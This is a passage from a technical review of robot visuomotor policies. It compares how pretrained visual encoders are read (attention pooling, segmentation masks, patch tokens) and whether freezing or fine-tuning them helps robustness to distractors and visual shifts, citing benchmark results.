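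DILL first trains a separate video encoder to produce the same features for a clip regardless of its camera angle, background, lighting or image quality. The policy must then predict those features for upcoming frames, and a further loss discourages the policy's own features from encoding the scene's appearance. In a LIBERO test with swapped camera angles, the basic policy never completed the instructed task and had a shortcut degree of 0.73. With DILL, success rose to 0.58 and the shortcut degree fell to 0.05. Predicting future features that still mixed the task with the scene's appearance left success at zero, with a shortcut degree of 0.65.

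When the pairings of target colour and camera angle were swapped on a real robot, DILL raised success from 29.7% to 80.2% and eliminated the observed shortcuts. A version that predicted features of the present instead of the future did just as well (83.3%), so the improvement seems to come mainly from insensitivity to appearance.

These results again concern a bias in the robot data. Kim and colleagues also tested on LIBERO-Plus, where the scenes look unfamiliar but nothing in them is paired with a particular wrong task. Domain mismatch is therefore a more likely cause of failure there. All the models in the table used only the main camera, with no wrist view.

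| Model | Original | Camera | Light | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% |
| DILL's images without its objectives | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% |

DILL has the best average over the four changes because of its advantage under camera changes and noise. OpenVLA-OFT did much better under new backgrounds, with 98% retention compared with DILL's 86%. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because both policies have the same architecture and used the same augmented images. They still differ by about 20 points under new backgrounds, so the training objective can change the outcome a great deal, whatever the backbone contributes.

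### Mismatch without a misleading cue

On an ordinary benchmark, an encoder that is poorly suited to the images can score as low as one that brings in spurious features. In tests by Dong and colleagues, for instance, CLIP and DINOv2 did relatively poorly in Meta-World. Nothing in those scenes points to a wrong action, so there is no reason to suspect a spurious feature. The two encoders may just represent cartoonish objects less usefully than the others do.

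Measuring the features directly doesn't settle the cause either. In *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap*, Yardi, Biruduganti and Ankile (2025) scored encoders on how well their features supported control and how little those features changed with irrelevant parts of the scene. Features from convolutional networks changed less than those from vision transformers, whereas Burns and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they measured success under shift. Both findings may be right, because a policy can ignore features that change. But a feature could change with the wallpaper because the encoder learned an association, because the image is unfamiliar, or because the feature accurately records the wallpaper.

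### The missing experiment in control

A planted-bias test would separate these possibilities, but published examples in robot control are hard to find, if any exist. None of the control studies described so far ran one. Gerigk and colleagues, Xing and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all planted their shortcuts in the robot data. The closest example on the encoder side is the network trained on Stylized ImageNet that did well in the tests by Burns and colleagues. Its pretraining images differed in a known way, but Burns and colleagues compared it with a varied set of other encoders and did not trace a particular wrong action to a particular cue.

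The experiment would take little compute, since Salman and colleagues were able to train an ImageNet ResNet-18, the type of network in PIE-G, in about an hour on one graphics processor. One could train two encoders, one on clean images and one on images with yellow squares added to the dogs, then freeze both and train identical policy heads on demonstrations that contain no squares. The test would be to put a yellow square in the robot's view and compare the two policies' actions. If the square disturbed only the policy with the biased encoder, neither the demonstrations nor the square's novelty could explain it.

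How much of an encoder's bias reaches the policy might well depend on which layer's features the policy uses. Salman and colleagues trained their new classifiers on the network's final features, where the link between square and dog should be strongest. PIE-G uses features from earlier layers, which mostly describe small regions of the image and may hardly encode the link. If so, an encoder that is strongly biased as a classifier could pass very little of that bias to the policy.

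## Does it matter how the policy reads the encoder's features?

Many policies read only the summary token of a vision transformer, or the average of a ResNet's final feature map. In both cases the policy head receives a single vector that mixes information about the object with information about the robot, the table and the wall.

Suppose a policy averages the features of 100 patches, of which 80 show the background and two show the object. If new wallpaper changes each background patch by the same amount, the average moves by 80% of that amount. If the object turns over and its patches change just as much, the average moves by only 2%, one fortieth as far. The policy head can't correct for this imbalance because averaging has removed the information about which patches changed.

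The summary token is a learned mixture rather than a plain average, but that mixture was learned in pretraining, without using the robot's task. A head that receives the patch tokens can learn its own weights for them, so the policy can lower the background strength $e$ from the worked illustration while the encoder stays frozen.

### Attentive feature aggregation

Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, put one small trainable layer between the frozen encoder and the policy head. The layer, AFA for short, computes

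$$\text{AFA}(q, F) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(F W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) F W_V$$

where $F$ has one row of features for each patch. The calculation has four steps:

1. The layer stores a query $q$, a list of trainable numbers that is the same for every image.
2. The matrix $W_K$ turns each patch's features into a key of length $d_k$. The dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, is the patch's score.
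3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The matrix $W_V$ turns each patch's features into a value, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

Training adjusts $q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ along with the head, using only the error in the predicted action. The layer runs its computation several times in parallel (12 times for a vision transformer), with separate weights for different groups of features.

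For example, an image might have three patches, which show a cup, a table and a wall. The keys have length 4, and their dot products with the query are 8, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives scores of 4, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the values are 1, 0.5 and 0, the output is 0.96. Then someone hangs a poster on the wall, which raises that patch's value from 0 to 3.

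| Scene | Weights (cup, table, wall) | Output of AFA | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wall | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Poster with a score of 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| Poster with a score of 4 | 0.488, 0.024, 0.488 | 1.96 | 1.50 |

An ordinary poster barely changes AFA's output but shifts the plain average by a whole unit. If the poster shows a cup and matches the query as well as the real cup does, it gets almost half the weight, and AFA's output also shifts by a whole unit. Attention therefore protects a policy from distractors that look unlike what the query has been trained to match.

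This approach has two further limits. If the demonstrations don't distinguish the object from a shortcut, the query can learn to attend to the shortcut, since attending to either one reduces the error in the predicted actions. Also, a vision transformer's layers repeatedly pass information between patches, so a patch that shows only the cup can still carry some information about the wall, which no choice of attention weights will remove.

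### Results under new textures and lighting

Tsagkas and colleagues tested AFA with 14 frozen encoders, half ResNets and half vision transformers. They trained policies by behaviour cloning on ten Meta-World tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task, five random seeds and no augmentation. At test time they either replaced the table's texture with one of 30 others, some with vivid patterns, or changed the brightness, position and direction of the lights.

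Under these shifts, AFA gave the highest success rate of the four ways of reading the features for 11 of the 14 encoders. Tsagkas and colleagues report that it tripled the success rate in many cases, including with VIP, VC-1, and a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet. In the training scenes, the average success rate rose only from 63.1% to 66.4%. *The Temporal Trap* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports gains that reached threefold on some tasks and were small only for drawer opening.

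Training success hardly changed, so greater general competence can't explain a gain of that size. The relative gains somewhat overstate AFA's benefit, since tripling is easier from a low starting point. The masked autoencoders' summary token also received no training signal during pretraining, which gave AFA more to improve. But VIP is a ResNet and has no such token, so the untrained token can't account for every large gain.

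CLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels did not benefit from AFA. For both, the original summary token did better under shift than any method of pooling the patches. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that the training objectives of these encoders emphasise the whole frame, which leaves the patch tokens less useful. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the original DINO also applies its loss only to the summary token, yet it gained from AFA. The third exception was R3M, for which another pooling method did slightly better than AFA.

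AFA also adds trainable parameters, so a larger policy might have done as well without attention. A comparison with two other pooling methods gives some evidence against this, though neither was matched to AFA in size:

- Spatial softmax turns each feature channel into a pair of coordinates, the average position at which that feature is active. It slightly raised success in the training scenes. Under the visual shifts it did worse than the unpooled features for all but three encoders.
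- TokenLearner computes several attention maps from the image and averages the features under each one. It did poorly in both the training and the changed scenes, although it too has trainable layers.

Spatial softmax cannot prioritise one object over another. If a bright pattern on the far side of the table activates a channel, that channel's average position moves towards it. TokenLearner's failure is harder to explain. Tsagkas and colleagues blame its averaging step, which discards information about position, but AFA's output is also a weighted average. One difference is that TokenLearner's weights don't have to add up to 1, so a busy scene can change the overall size of its output as well as the mix of features in it.

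The benefit carried over to a real robot. With 60 demonstrations and a DINOv3 encoder, a small arm learned to put a cardboard box in a tin. Tsagkas and colleagues then scattered up to seven everyday objects around the scene. The policy's score fell from 87.5% to 17.5% without AFA (20% retention) and from 85.0% to 75.0% with it (88% retention). Each score comes from 20 trials, with half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it, and a gap this wide is very unlikely to be chance. In a second test, another arm pushed an object across a table under new lighting and with distractors, and scored 0% without AFA and 100% with it, but this test had only 16 trials in the changed scenes.

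Tsagkas and colleagues also measured where the transformers' attention fell. Policies did better under shift when more of the attention lay on the robot and the objects it had to handle ($\rho = 0.81$), and when it was concentrated in a few places ($\rho = -0.87$ for its entropy, a measure of spread). The first measure resembles the segmentation score but counts only the objects that matter to the task. The plots include encoders both with and without AFA, so the correlations may partly reflect the fact that AFA both focuses attention and improves success.

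### Keeping every patch

AFA still reduces the image to one vector. The alternative is to give the policy every patch token and let a larger head sort them out. *Patch Policy* (2026) does this with a transformer head in which all the patches of a frame can exchange information, while information from later frames can't reach earlier ones. The encoder stays frozen. The table compares three ways of reading WebSSL, an encoder trained with DINO's method on web images, when a diffusion policy produces the actions. (A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of movements.)

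| Task and maximum score | Summary token | Average of patches | All patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (1) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| LIBERO Goal (1) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| BlockPush (2) | 0.99 | 1.34 | 1.65 |
| Cube (2) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.73 |

Summarizing the encoder's features in a single vector can lose information that some tasks need. In the Cube task, the arm has to stack two cubes that start in random positions. A policy given a single vector almost never succeeded, while the same policy given all the patch features usually did. On Push-T and LIBERO Goal, the average of the patch features was enough.

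Another experiment compressed the 256 patches of a frozen DINOv2 before the head received them. The score on Push-T fell from 0.69 to 0.52 with 64 patches and to 0.48 with one. Most of the drop came with the compression to 64, so the trainable compressor may have lowered the score as much as the reduced resolution did.

None of these four tasks included a visual shift. An appendix reports a closer test, in which policies trained on real recordings ran in simulated scenes with varied backgrounds and objects. Over 5,000 episodes per task, the patch-based policy beat an earlier policy with pooled features by 79.5% to 75.8% at picking up objects, 71.4% to 67.9% at opening doors and drawers, and 92.4% to 86.5% at closing them. Those gaps are too large for chance but much smaller than the ones AFA produced. There is also no score for the training conditions, so retention and the absolute drop can't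 be calculated. Keeping more spatial detail clearly makes some policies more capable, but it is less certain that it makes them more robust, because the extra tokens also describe the background in more detail.

A policy can also keep spatial detail by reading an earlier layer, as PIE-G did. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of layer depends on the pooling method. Its experiments used a ResNet-18 and images of 76 × 76 pixels. At that size, the second of the network's four groups of layers gives a 10 × 10 grid of features, and the last gives a 3 × 3 grid in which every position can draw on the whole image.

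Their module, FocusPool, is similar to AFA, but its query changes during the task. The module first adjusts the query using the position and grip of the robot's hand. It then pools the patches three times, using each result to adjust the query for the next round. A robot that has just grasped a block can therefore look for the place to put it. Early in training, a weak extra loss also steers the attention towards the place the hand will reach next.

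On six simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, FocusPool had an average success rate of 52.7%, compared with 35.7% for spatial softmax and 36.0% for AFA. FocusPool did best with features from the first two groups of layers, while the simpler methods did best with later ones. AFA reached 36.0% only after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder. With the encoder frozen, as in AFA's original design, its success rate was close to zero. A likely reason is that the coarse final grid loses detail these tasks need for precise placement, so attention can't select it.

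Wang and colleagues ran no separate test with a visual shift, so FocusPool's lead shows competence rather than robustness. Their results are consistent with those of Tsagkas and colleagues, who also found almost no benefit from AFA in the training scenes. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a readout can ignore distractors well without being good at finding fine detail.

### Telling the policy where the objects are

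In all these methods, the policy has to learn which patches are relevant from the action error alone. Pretrained segmentation models, which outline objects in an image, can supply that information directly. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) uses them in reinforcement learning. For each frame, a frozen detector takes a short list of words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background", and proposes boxes. A second frozen model turns each box into a mask. SegDAC then averages the patch features under each mask to make one token per segment, and adds a code for the position of its box.

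The number of tokens changes from frame to frame as objects appear or overlap. A transformer takes however many there are, along with the robot's joint readings, and outputs the action. The list of words deliberately includes "background". Brown and Berseth found that adding a background token improved robustness, apparently because the policy then had to learn to ignore it.

On eight simulated manipulation tasks with 12 kinds of visual change, SegDAC outperformed earlier methods designed for visual generalization by a relative 15% at the easy level, 66% at the medium level and 88% at the hardest. It did so without augmentation and learned about as fast as DrQ-v2. SegDAC also differs from the other methods in its encoder and policy network, so these gains reflect the whole system and not segmentation alone.

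Segment tokens also depend on the detector. If it misses the cube, the cube gets no token of its own, and its features are at best averaged into some larger region. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, reduce this dependence by using masks as prompts. Their encoder computes DINOv2 patch features for the full image and then adds a learned marker to the patches inside each mask:

$$S_i = F_i + P_i + \sum_r M_i^{(r)} e_r$$

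Here $F_i$ is the feature vector of patch $i$, $P_i$ encodes its position, $M_i^{(r)}$ is 1 if the patch lies inside mask $r$ and 0 otherwise, and $e_r$ is the marker for that mask. All patches are kept, and a small transformer exchanges information between marked and unmarked patches before the encoder averages them. DINOv2 is fine-tuned together with the policy, so the results don't come from a frozen encoder.

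Qi and Yang compared five designs on seven simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task. The policies trained with perfect masks from the simulator but used predicted masks in the tests.

| How the policy uses masks | New positions | Added clutter | New object colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes everything else from the image | 8.1% | 6.3% | 12.0% |
| Deletes everything else from a 3D point cloud | 28.6% | 16.4% | 14.2% |
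| Receives them as extra image channels | 55.9% | 36.8% | 35.1% |
| Uses them as prompts (RoboMP-DINOv2) | 60.7% | 59.7% | 72.5% |
| Uses no masks (DINOv2) | 50.7% | 41.0% | 19.1% |

In the first column's tests, the objects had moved, so the lead of 60.7% over 50.7% shows better spatial generalization, not robustness to a visual shift. In the clutter column, which tests distractors, RoboMP-DINOv2 scored almost as well as in clean scenes, while the policy without masks lost about ten points.

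The third column overstates the benefit of prompting. All five policies trained on randomly recoloured images for that test, but the recolouring covered only the masked objects for policies with masks and the entire image for the policy without them. In a harder test on three tasks, which combined new colours with clutter, the policy without prompts averaged about 1% when trained with whole-image recolouring and 19% when trained with only the objects recoloured. RoboMP-DINOv2 reached 29%. Much of the improvement therefore came from recolouring only the objects during training, and less from how the policy read the features.

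Qi and Yang also compared the features of each scene with and without clutter. In the task where two arms stack cubes, clutter moved RoboMP-DINOv2's features slightly more than plain DINOv2's (5.9% of their length versus 5.6%). Yet RoboMP-DINOv2 succeeded in 81% of the cluttered trials and plain DINOv2 in 41%. Here too, how far the features move is a poor predictor of how the policy will perform.

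### When a mask hides something useful

Deleting the background is the most direct way to make a policy ignore it, and in a simple scene it can be the best way. In a cube-placing task, where the masks contained everything the robot needed, the policy that kept only the masked 3D points succeeded in 78% of the cluttered trials, compared with 56% for RoboMP-DINOv2.

The result reversed when something outside the masks mattered. In one task, the robot had to put a can in a target area, sometimes with an obstacle in the way that had no mask. The policy with masked 3D points succeeded 84% of the time when the path was clear but only 7% when the obstacle was present, because the obstacle's points had been deleted from its input. RoboMP-DINOv2 fell from 86% to 83%, and DINOv2 without masks fell from 82% to 75%.

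Augmentation can hide context in the same way. In a simulated kitchen, a green light on the stove meant the robot should take the pot off, and a red light meant it should put butter in. A policy trained with random colours over the whole image succeeded 25% of the time under the green light and 19% under the red. RoboMP-DINOv2, whose training did not alter the light's colour, succeeded 88% and 71% of the time.

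A wrong mask causes different problems in each design. If a policy deletes unmasked pixels and the mask misses the can, the can is lost from the input and no head can recover it. If the mask is only a prompt, the can's features survive, but the marker may be on the wrong object, and the policy has learned to rely on it. Qi and Yang show examples of imperfect masks from their tests, and the policy worked reasonably well with them overall. They didn't corrupt the masks by controlled amounts, so it is unclear how bad a mask has to be before the prompt does more harm than good.

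Giving the policy masks as extra image channels also keeps all the original pixels, but in the obstacle task the policy's success rate fell from 77% in clean scenes to 3% in cluttered ones. This is evidently not enough if the policy doesn't learn to combine the pixels with the masks.

### Masks during training only

If masks are unreliable while the robot is working, one option is to use them only while it learns. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained a small network to predict, from the image and the instruction, how relevant each region is. The name refers to the fovea, the part of the eye that sees fine detail. During fine-tuning, an extra loss compares the policy's attention with the predicted mask:

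$$\mathcal{L}_{AFP} = \left\lVert \frac{\bar a}{\sum_i \bar a_i} - \frac{w}{\sum_i w_i} \right\rVert^2$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the policy's average attention to patch $i$ and $w_i$ is the mask's value there. When this loss pulls the weights in a direction that would worsen the predicted actions, the training procedure removes the conflicting part of the update. Afterwards the policy runs on ordinary images, with no mask.

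Sun and colleagues fine-tuned four large robot models on eight simulated tasks. They then placed three to five unrelated objects with random materials on the table. The averages below are calculated from their results for each task. (Motus predicts future frames as well as actions, and the other three are vision-language-action models.)

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning: training scene | Ordinary: distractors | With masks: training scene | With masks: distractors |
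|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 78% | 34% | 82% | 64% |
| OpenVLA | 61% | 27% | 65% | 50% |
| π0.5 | 83% | 41% | 88% | 71% |
| Motus | 86% | 53% | 89% | 79% |

For π0.5, retention rose from 50% to 81%. On a real arm, across five tasks with 30 trials per condition, its average success rose from 27% to 53% with distractors and from 60% to 69% in the training scene. All four models improved on every task with distractors. The architecture and demonstrations stayed the same, so they don't explain the gains.

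The reason it works is less clear than the results suggest. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcuts, because the ordinary policies' attention overlapped very little with the regions a person had marked as relevant. For π0.5 the overlap was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it was just as low in the training scene as with distractors (0.16), and the policy succeeded 83% of the time there without distractors. A policy can evidently work with poorly placed attention, though it may be easier to disrupt when something new appears.

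The method moves the work of producing masks from deployment to training, where people first have to mark the relevant regions in many recordings. Some of the recordings Sun and colleagues used came from the same simulator and laboratory scenes as the tests, so a new workplace might need new annotation. They also warn that the mask network may fail when it is ambiguous which objects are relevant. The objects they added were irrelevant by design, so the tests don't show what happens when an obstacle appears in a region the policy has learned to ignore.

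## Should the encoder stay frozen or be fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's features themselves, while attention layers and masks change which features the policy uses. It can add details that the task needs but pretraining left out. It can also undo the invariance learned in pretraining, especially since robot recordings cover few scenes and often contain shortcuts.

The results so far are mixed. Fine-tuning the encoder lowered PIE-G's return under hard video backgrounds. In DreamerV3, fully fine-tuned encoders were among the worst under the hardest shifts, although partially fine-tuned ones mostly beat frozen ones. In tests by Hansen and colleagues, a small network trained entirely on the task beat every frozen encoder once it used suitable augmentation.

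### How fine-tuning can break a good encoder

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed the trade-off in a model simple enough to solve. An encoder matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features, and a head $v$ turns those into a number:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

Let each row of $X$ be a training input and let $Y$ hold the correct outputs. The training loss is $\lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2$, and its gradient for the encoder is

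$$\nabla_B = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

As in the linear example of Salman and colleagues, fine-tuning changes the encoder $B$ only along directions spanned by the training inputs, so its response $Bu$ to any direction $u$ orthogonal to them stays as it was after pretraining. The head $v$, however, multiplies the features of every input. Training fits it to the changed features, and it then produces wrong outputs for features that haven't changed.

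Fine-tuning can destroy an invariance, as a small example shows. Suppose a robot must produce the action $2u$ for an object at position $u$. The position is input $x_1$ when the object is on the old table and input $x_2$ when it is on a new one. The pretrained encoder computes $z = x_1 + x_2$, so its output is the same on both tables. All the demonstrations use the old table, and the head starts at zero.

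| Training method | Head | Encoder weight, old table | Encoder weight, new table | Action at $u = 0.5$, old table | Action at $u = 0.5$, new table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything fine-tuned | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The frozen and fine-tuned policies are both perfect on the old table. Fine-tuning raises the head's weight and the encoder's old-table weight together, so the head's weight stops at 1.25 and the robot reaches only 62% of the way on the new table. Stopping early doesn't help, because the head's weight rises steadily from zero to 1.25. Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that no point during fine-tuning does well outside the training conditions compared with a frozen encoder.

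Their comparison rests on several assumptions:

- The encoder and head are linear, the loss is the squared error, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps.
- The head starts from zero or from random values.
- The pretrained features are close to ideal ones that would give the right output everywhere.
- The training inputs leave many directions uncovered, and the test inputs contain some of those directions.

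The third assumption matters most for robots, because the argument for freezing no longer holds if the pretrained features lack something the task needs. The model is also of limited use for pure distractors. If the encoder does not respond to a poster that never appears in training, then $Bu = 0$ both before and after fine-tuning. In a deep network, the same weights process posters and objects, so fine-tuning may make the encoder respond to the poster.

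Kumar and colleagues tested image classifiers built on good pretrained encoders, such as CLIP, on ten distribution shifts. Compared with training only a linear head, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 83% to 85% in the training conditions but lowered it from 66% to 59% under shift. Fine-tuning did better under shift when the pretrained features were of lower quality or when the test images closely resembled the training images.

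A simple remedy is to train the head first with the encoder frozen, then fine-tune everything. In the example above, the head would reach 2 in the first stage and the error would be zero, so the second stage would change nothing. Compared with full fine-tuning from the start, this raised accuracy by ten points on the ten shifts and by one point in the training conditions.

### The conflict in vision-language-action models

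Fine-tuning the visual encoder is common in vision-language-action models. Three recent studies measured the effect of freezing it instead, and their results differed widely.

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned several vision-language models into robot policies by adding less than 1% new parameters. The policies received one camera image and no joint readings. For SimplerEnv, they trained on BridgeData V2, a set of real robot recordings, and were tested on four similar tasks in simulation. For Calvin, another simulator, they trained in three scenes and were scored in a fourth by how many of five consecutive tasks they completed.

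| Base model | SimplerEnv, all trained | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen | Calvin, all trained | Calvin, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 48.0% | 24.0% | 3.86 | 2.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 46.8% | 25.5% | 4.06 | 2.82 |
| PaliGemma | 55.3% | 13.3% | 3.51 | 0.50 |

Freezing the encoder lowered SimplerEnv scores by 21 to 42 points. A shortage of trainable parameters can't explain the drop. The larger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters with its encoder frozen, twice as many as the smaller model has in total, yet it did much worse than the smaller model did when fully trained. Freezing the word embeddings instead made almost no difference.

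To find out what the encoder was missing, Zhang and colleagues then trained a Qwen3-VL model to predict robot actions from BridgeData V2 images in a question-answering format before building the policy. The policy's success rate was 45.7% when they trained the encoder in this step and froze it afterwards, 28.0% when they froze it in both steps, and 27.6% without this step. Freezing the encoder during policy training thus lowered success by about 14 percentage points if it had already been trained on actions, compared with about 29 points if it had not.

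That extra step used only real images, so the encoder can't have improved by getting used to simulated graphics. Zhang and colleagues conclude that features learned for describing images lack the fine detail that control requires. That is likely, but the step also exposed the encoder to robot arms and tabletops, and no comparison separates the effect of those images from the effect of the actions.

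The second result is more extreme. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA, a model already trained on a large collection of robot recordings, on 1,400 simulated demonstrations with 16 objects and 16 tables. It used low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to each layer while the original weights stay fixed. It then tested the policies on 13 kinds of change. The averages below are calculated from the separate results.

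| Method | Visual changes (5 tests) | New objects and instructions (5 tests) | New positions and poses (3 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66% | 53% | 33% |
| Encoder frozen | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Fine-tuning with an alignment loss | 72% | 61% | 39% |

The frozen policy failed about as badly when only positions changed as when textures changed. It had probably never learned the tasks, so its score is weak evidence about robustness. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that the frozen features no longer matched the action components as training changed them. It is unclear why this would happen, because the rest of the network trains on top of those features and can adapt to them. The policies also shared the same training settings, which may have suited the frozen one poorly.

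*MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found instead that freezing the visual encoders generally helped. Its main test model, MiniVLA-OFT, combines DINOv2 and SigLIP with a small, 0.5-billion-parameter language model. The model had no earlier robot training before it was trained on BridgeData V2 tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on the same four SimplerEnv tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, and also placed three of the tasks in unseen environments.

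| What they froze | Four original tasks | Unseen environments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5% | 32.7% |
| SigLIP only | 31.0% | 29.3% |

Freezing either encoder more than doubled success on both the original tasks and those in unseen environments. The fully tuned policy performed poorly in both settings and lost almost nothing when the environment changed, so freezing improved its general competence and there was little lost robustness to restore. Results varied a lot by task. For example, success at putting an eggplant in a basket was 2% with nothing frozen, 42% with DINOv2 frozen and 90% with SigLIP frozen.

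With a different model, VLA-Adapter, freezing both encoders raised success on the 90 training tasks of the LIBERO simulator from 83% to 92%, while freezing only SigLIP lowered it to 73%. On LIBERO tasks absent from training, every version averaged below 5% success, which is too low to compare the methods.

### What could explain the conflict?

| | Zhang and colleagues | Kachaev and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
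|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-VL, PaliGemma | OpenVLA | MiniVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter |
| Earlier robot training | None | Extensive | None |
| How the other parts trained | All weights | Low-rank adapters | All weights |
| Training data | Real recordings; Calvin | 1,400 simulated demonstrations | Real recordings; LIBERO |
| Type of test | Simulated copies of real tasks; a new Calvin scene | 13 changes to simulated scenes | Simulated copies of real tasks; unseen environments; new LIBERO tasks |
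| Effect of freezing the encoder | Loss of 21 to 42 points on SimplerEnv | Near-total failure | Gain of about 7 points on SimplerEnv |

The clearest clue to why the studies disagree comes from four SimplerEnv tasks that two of them share. With a fully frozen encoder, Zhang and colleagues' policies succeeded 13% to 26% of the time and Huang and colleagues' policy succeeded 20% of the time, so the frozen results are quite similar. With full fine-tuning, success rates were 47% to 55% in one study but 13.5% in the other. The studies therefore disagree mostly about how well full fine-tuning works, and freezing looks good when compared with a weak fully tuned baseline.

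The small language model doesn't fully explain that weak baseline. Huang and colleagues also trained MiniVLA-VQ, which has the same encoders and language model but represents actions as discrete codes, and it reached 44% with full fine-tuning. The action format or the training settings probably matter more. Huang and colleagues tested freezing only on the weaker model, so it's unclear whether it would have helped the stronger one.

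The type of encoder could matter too. MiniVLA-OFT has two encoders and did best with one frozen and the other trainable, which isn't an option for a model with a single encoder. DINOv2 may also supply spatial detail that image-text encoders lack, as Huang and colleagues argue. But OpenVLA also contains both DINOv2 and SigLIP, and freezing them severely hurt its performance. On LIBERO, VLA-Adapter also received joint readings and a wrist camera view, which could make up for details missing from frozen features.

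Earlier robot training makes the OpenVLA result more puzzling, because the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that an encoder already tuned on robot actions should lose less performance when frozen. Low-rank adapters may have let the rest of the network change too little to adapt to the fixed features, or the frozen run may just have trained badly. Keeping the encoder frozen while training all of OpenVLA's other weights would help decide between these explanations.

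None of the studies isolates the effect of freezing on robustness to distractors. Zhang and colleagues report no score on an unshifted version of either test, and neither do Kachaev and colleagues, so readers cannot calculate retention from their results. They do show convincingly that a frozen encoder can leave a vision-language-action model much less capable.

### What fine-tuning erases

Although full fine-tuning often works better, there is direct evidence that the model loses pretrained features. Kachaev and colleagues compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it came from, by asking each where a named sign or symbol was in a picture. Accuracy fell from 62% to 32% for weather symbols and from 62% to 24% for public information signs. It stayed at 69% for colours, perhaps because robot tasks often use colour and training on them maintains that knowledge.

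These figures cover the whole network, including its language model, and a robot can work well without recognising a weather symbol. A linear classifier trained on OpenVLA's visual features measures the encoder more directly. Its accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet fell only from 79.9% to 77.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on the simulated demonstrations. OpenVLA had already had one round of robot training, so much of the damage may have happened earlier.

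### Keeping a frozen copy

The simplest compromise, training the head before everything else, may not carry over to these models because it depends on finding a good head while the pretrained network stays frozen. When Huang and colleagues froze both visual encoders and the whole language model, MiniVLA-OFT never succeeded on SimplerEnv, and VLA-Adapter reached only 19% on LIBERO. After a first stage like that, the second stage would start from a poor head.

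Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, run two encoders side by side and join their outputs:

$$z = [\,\phi_{frozen}(o)\;\Vert\;\phi_{train}(o)\,]$$

One training recipe combines a frozen encoder, which keeps the pretrained features available, with a trainable one, which can learn what the task needs. If a model has only one encoder, the recipe duplicates it and freezes one copy. If it has two, as OpenVLA does, the recipe freezes one of them. The model also writes its actions as strings of digits, and half of each training batch is ordinary vision-language data.

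Combining a frozen encoder with digit strings and mixed data raised OpenVLA's success from 52.4% to 76.6% on SimplerEnv tasks with varied backgrounds, table textures, lighting, distractor objects and camera positions. Most of that gain came from the digit strings and mixed data, which together reached 73.1% without the frozen encoder. Adding the frozen encoder raised success by another 3.5 points. When the background was masked out instead, the frozen encoder added only 0.2 points (76.4% against 76.2%).

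The baseline is also strange because ordinary OpenVLA scored only 35.0% in scenes that closely matched its training data, well below its 52.4% in the varied ones. It therefore shows no obvious loss of robustness to repair, so at least part of the recipe's large gain must come from better general competence.

Tests on a real robot arm give better evidence for the recipe as a whole. In 25 trials per condition, OpenVLA picked up a carrot 32% of the time, and 20% of the time with a knife nearby. With the recipe, it succeeded 60% and 48% of the time, so retention, the share of the original success rate that remains when a distractor is added, rose from 63% to 80%. When the task was to pick up a knife with a carrot nearby, retention rose from 33% to 56%. The ordinary policies often reached for the nearest object instead of the one they had been told to pick up. These tests didn't include a version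 of the recipe without the frozen encoder, so the encoder's share of the improvement is unknown. The recipe also slowed each OpenVLA decision from 1.53 to 2.30 seconds.

### Aligning features with a teacher

Kachaev and colleagues let the encoder change but add a loss that ties the model's visual features to those of a frozen teacher network. For each of $k$ image patches, a fixed projection turns the model's internal features into a vector $u_j$, and the loss rewards similarity to the teacher's features $z_j$:

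$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{action} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{sim}(u_j, z_j), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

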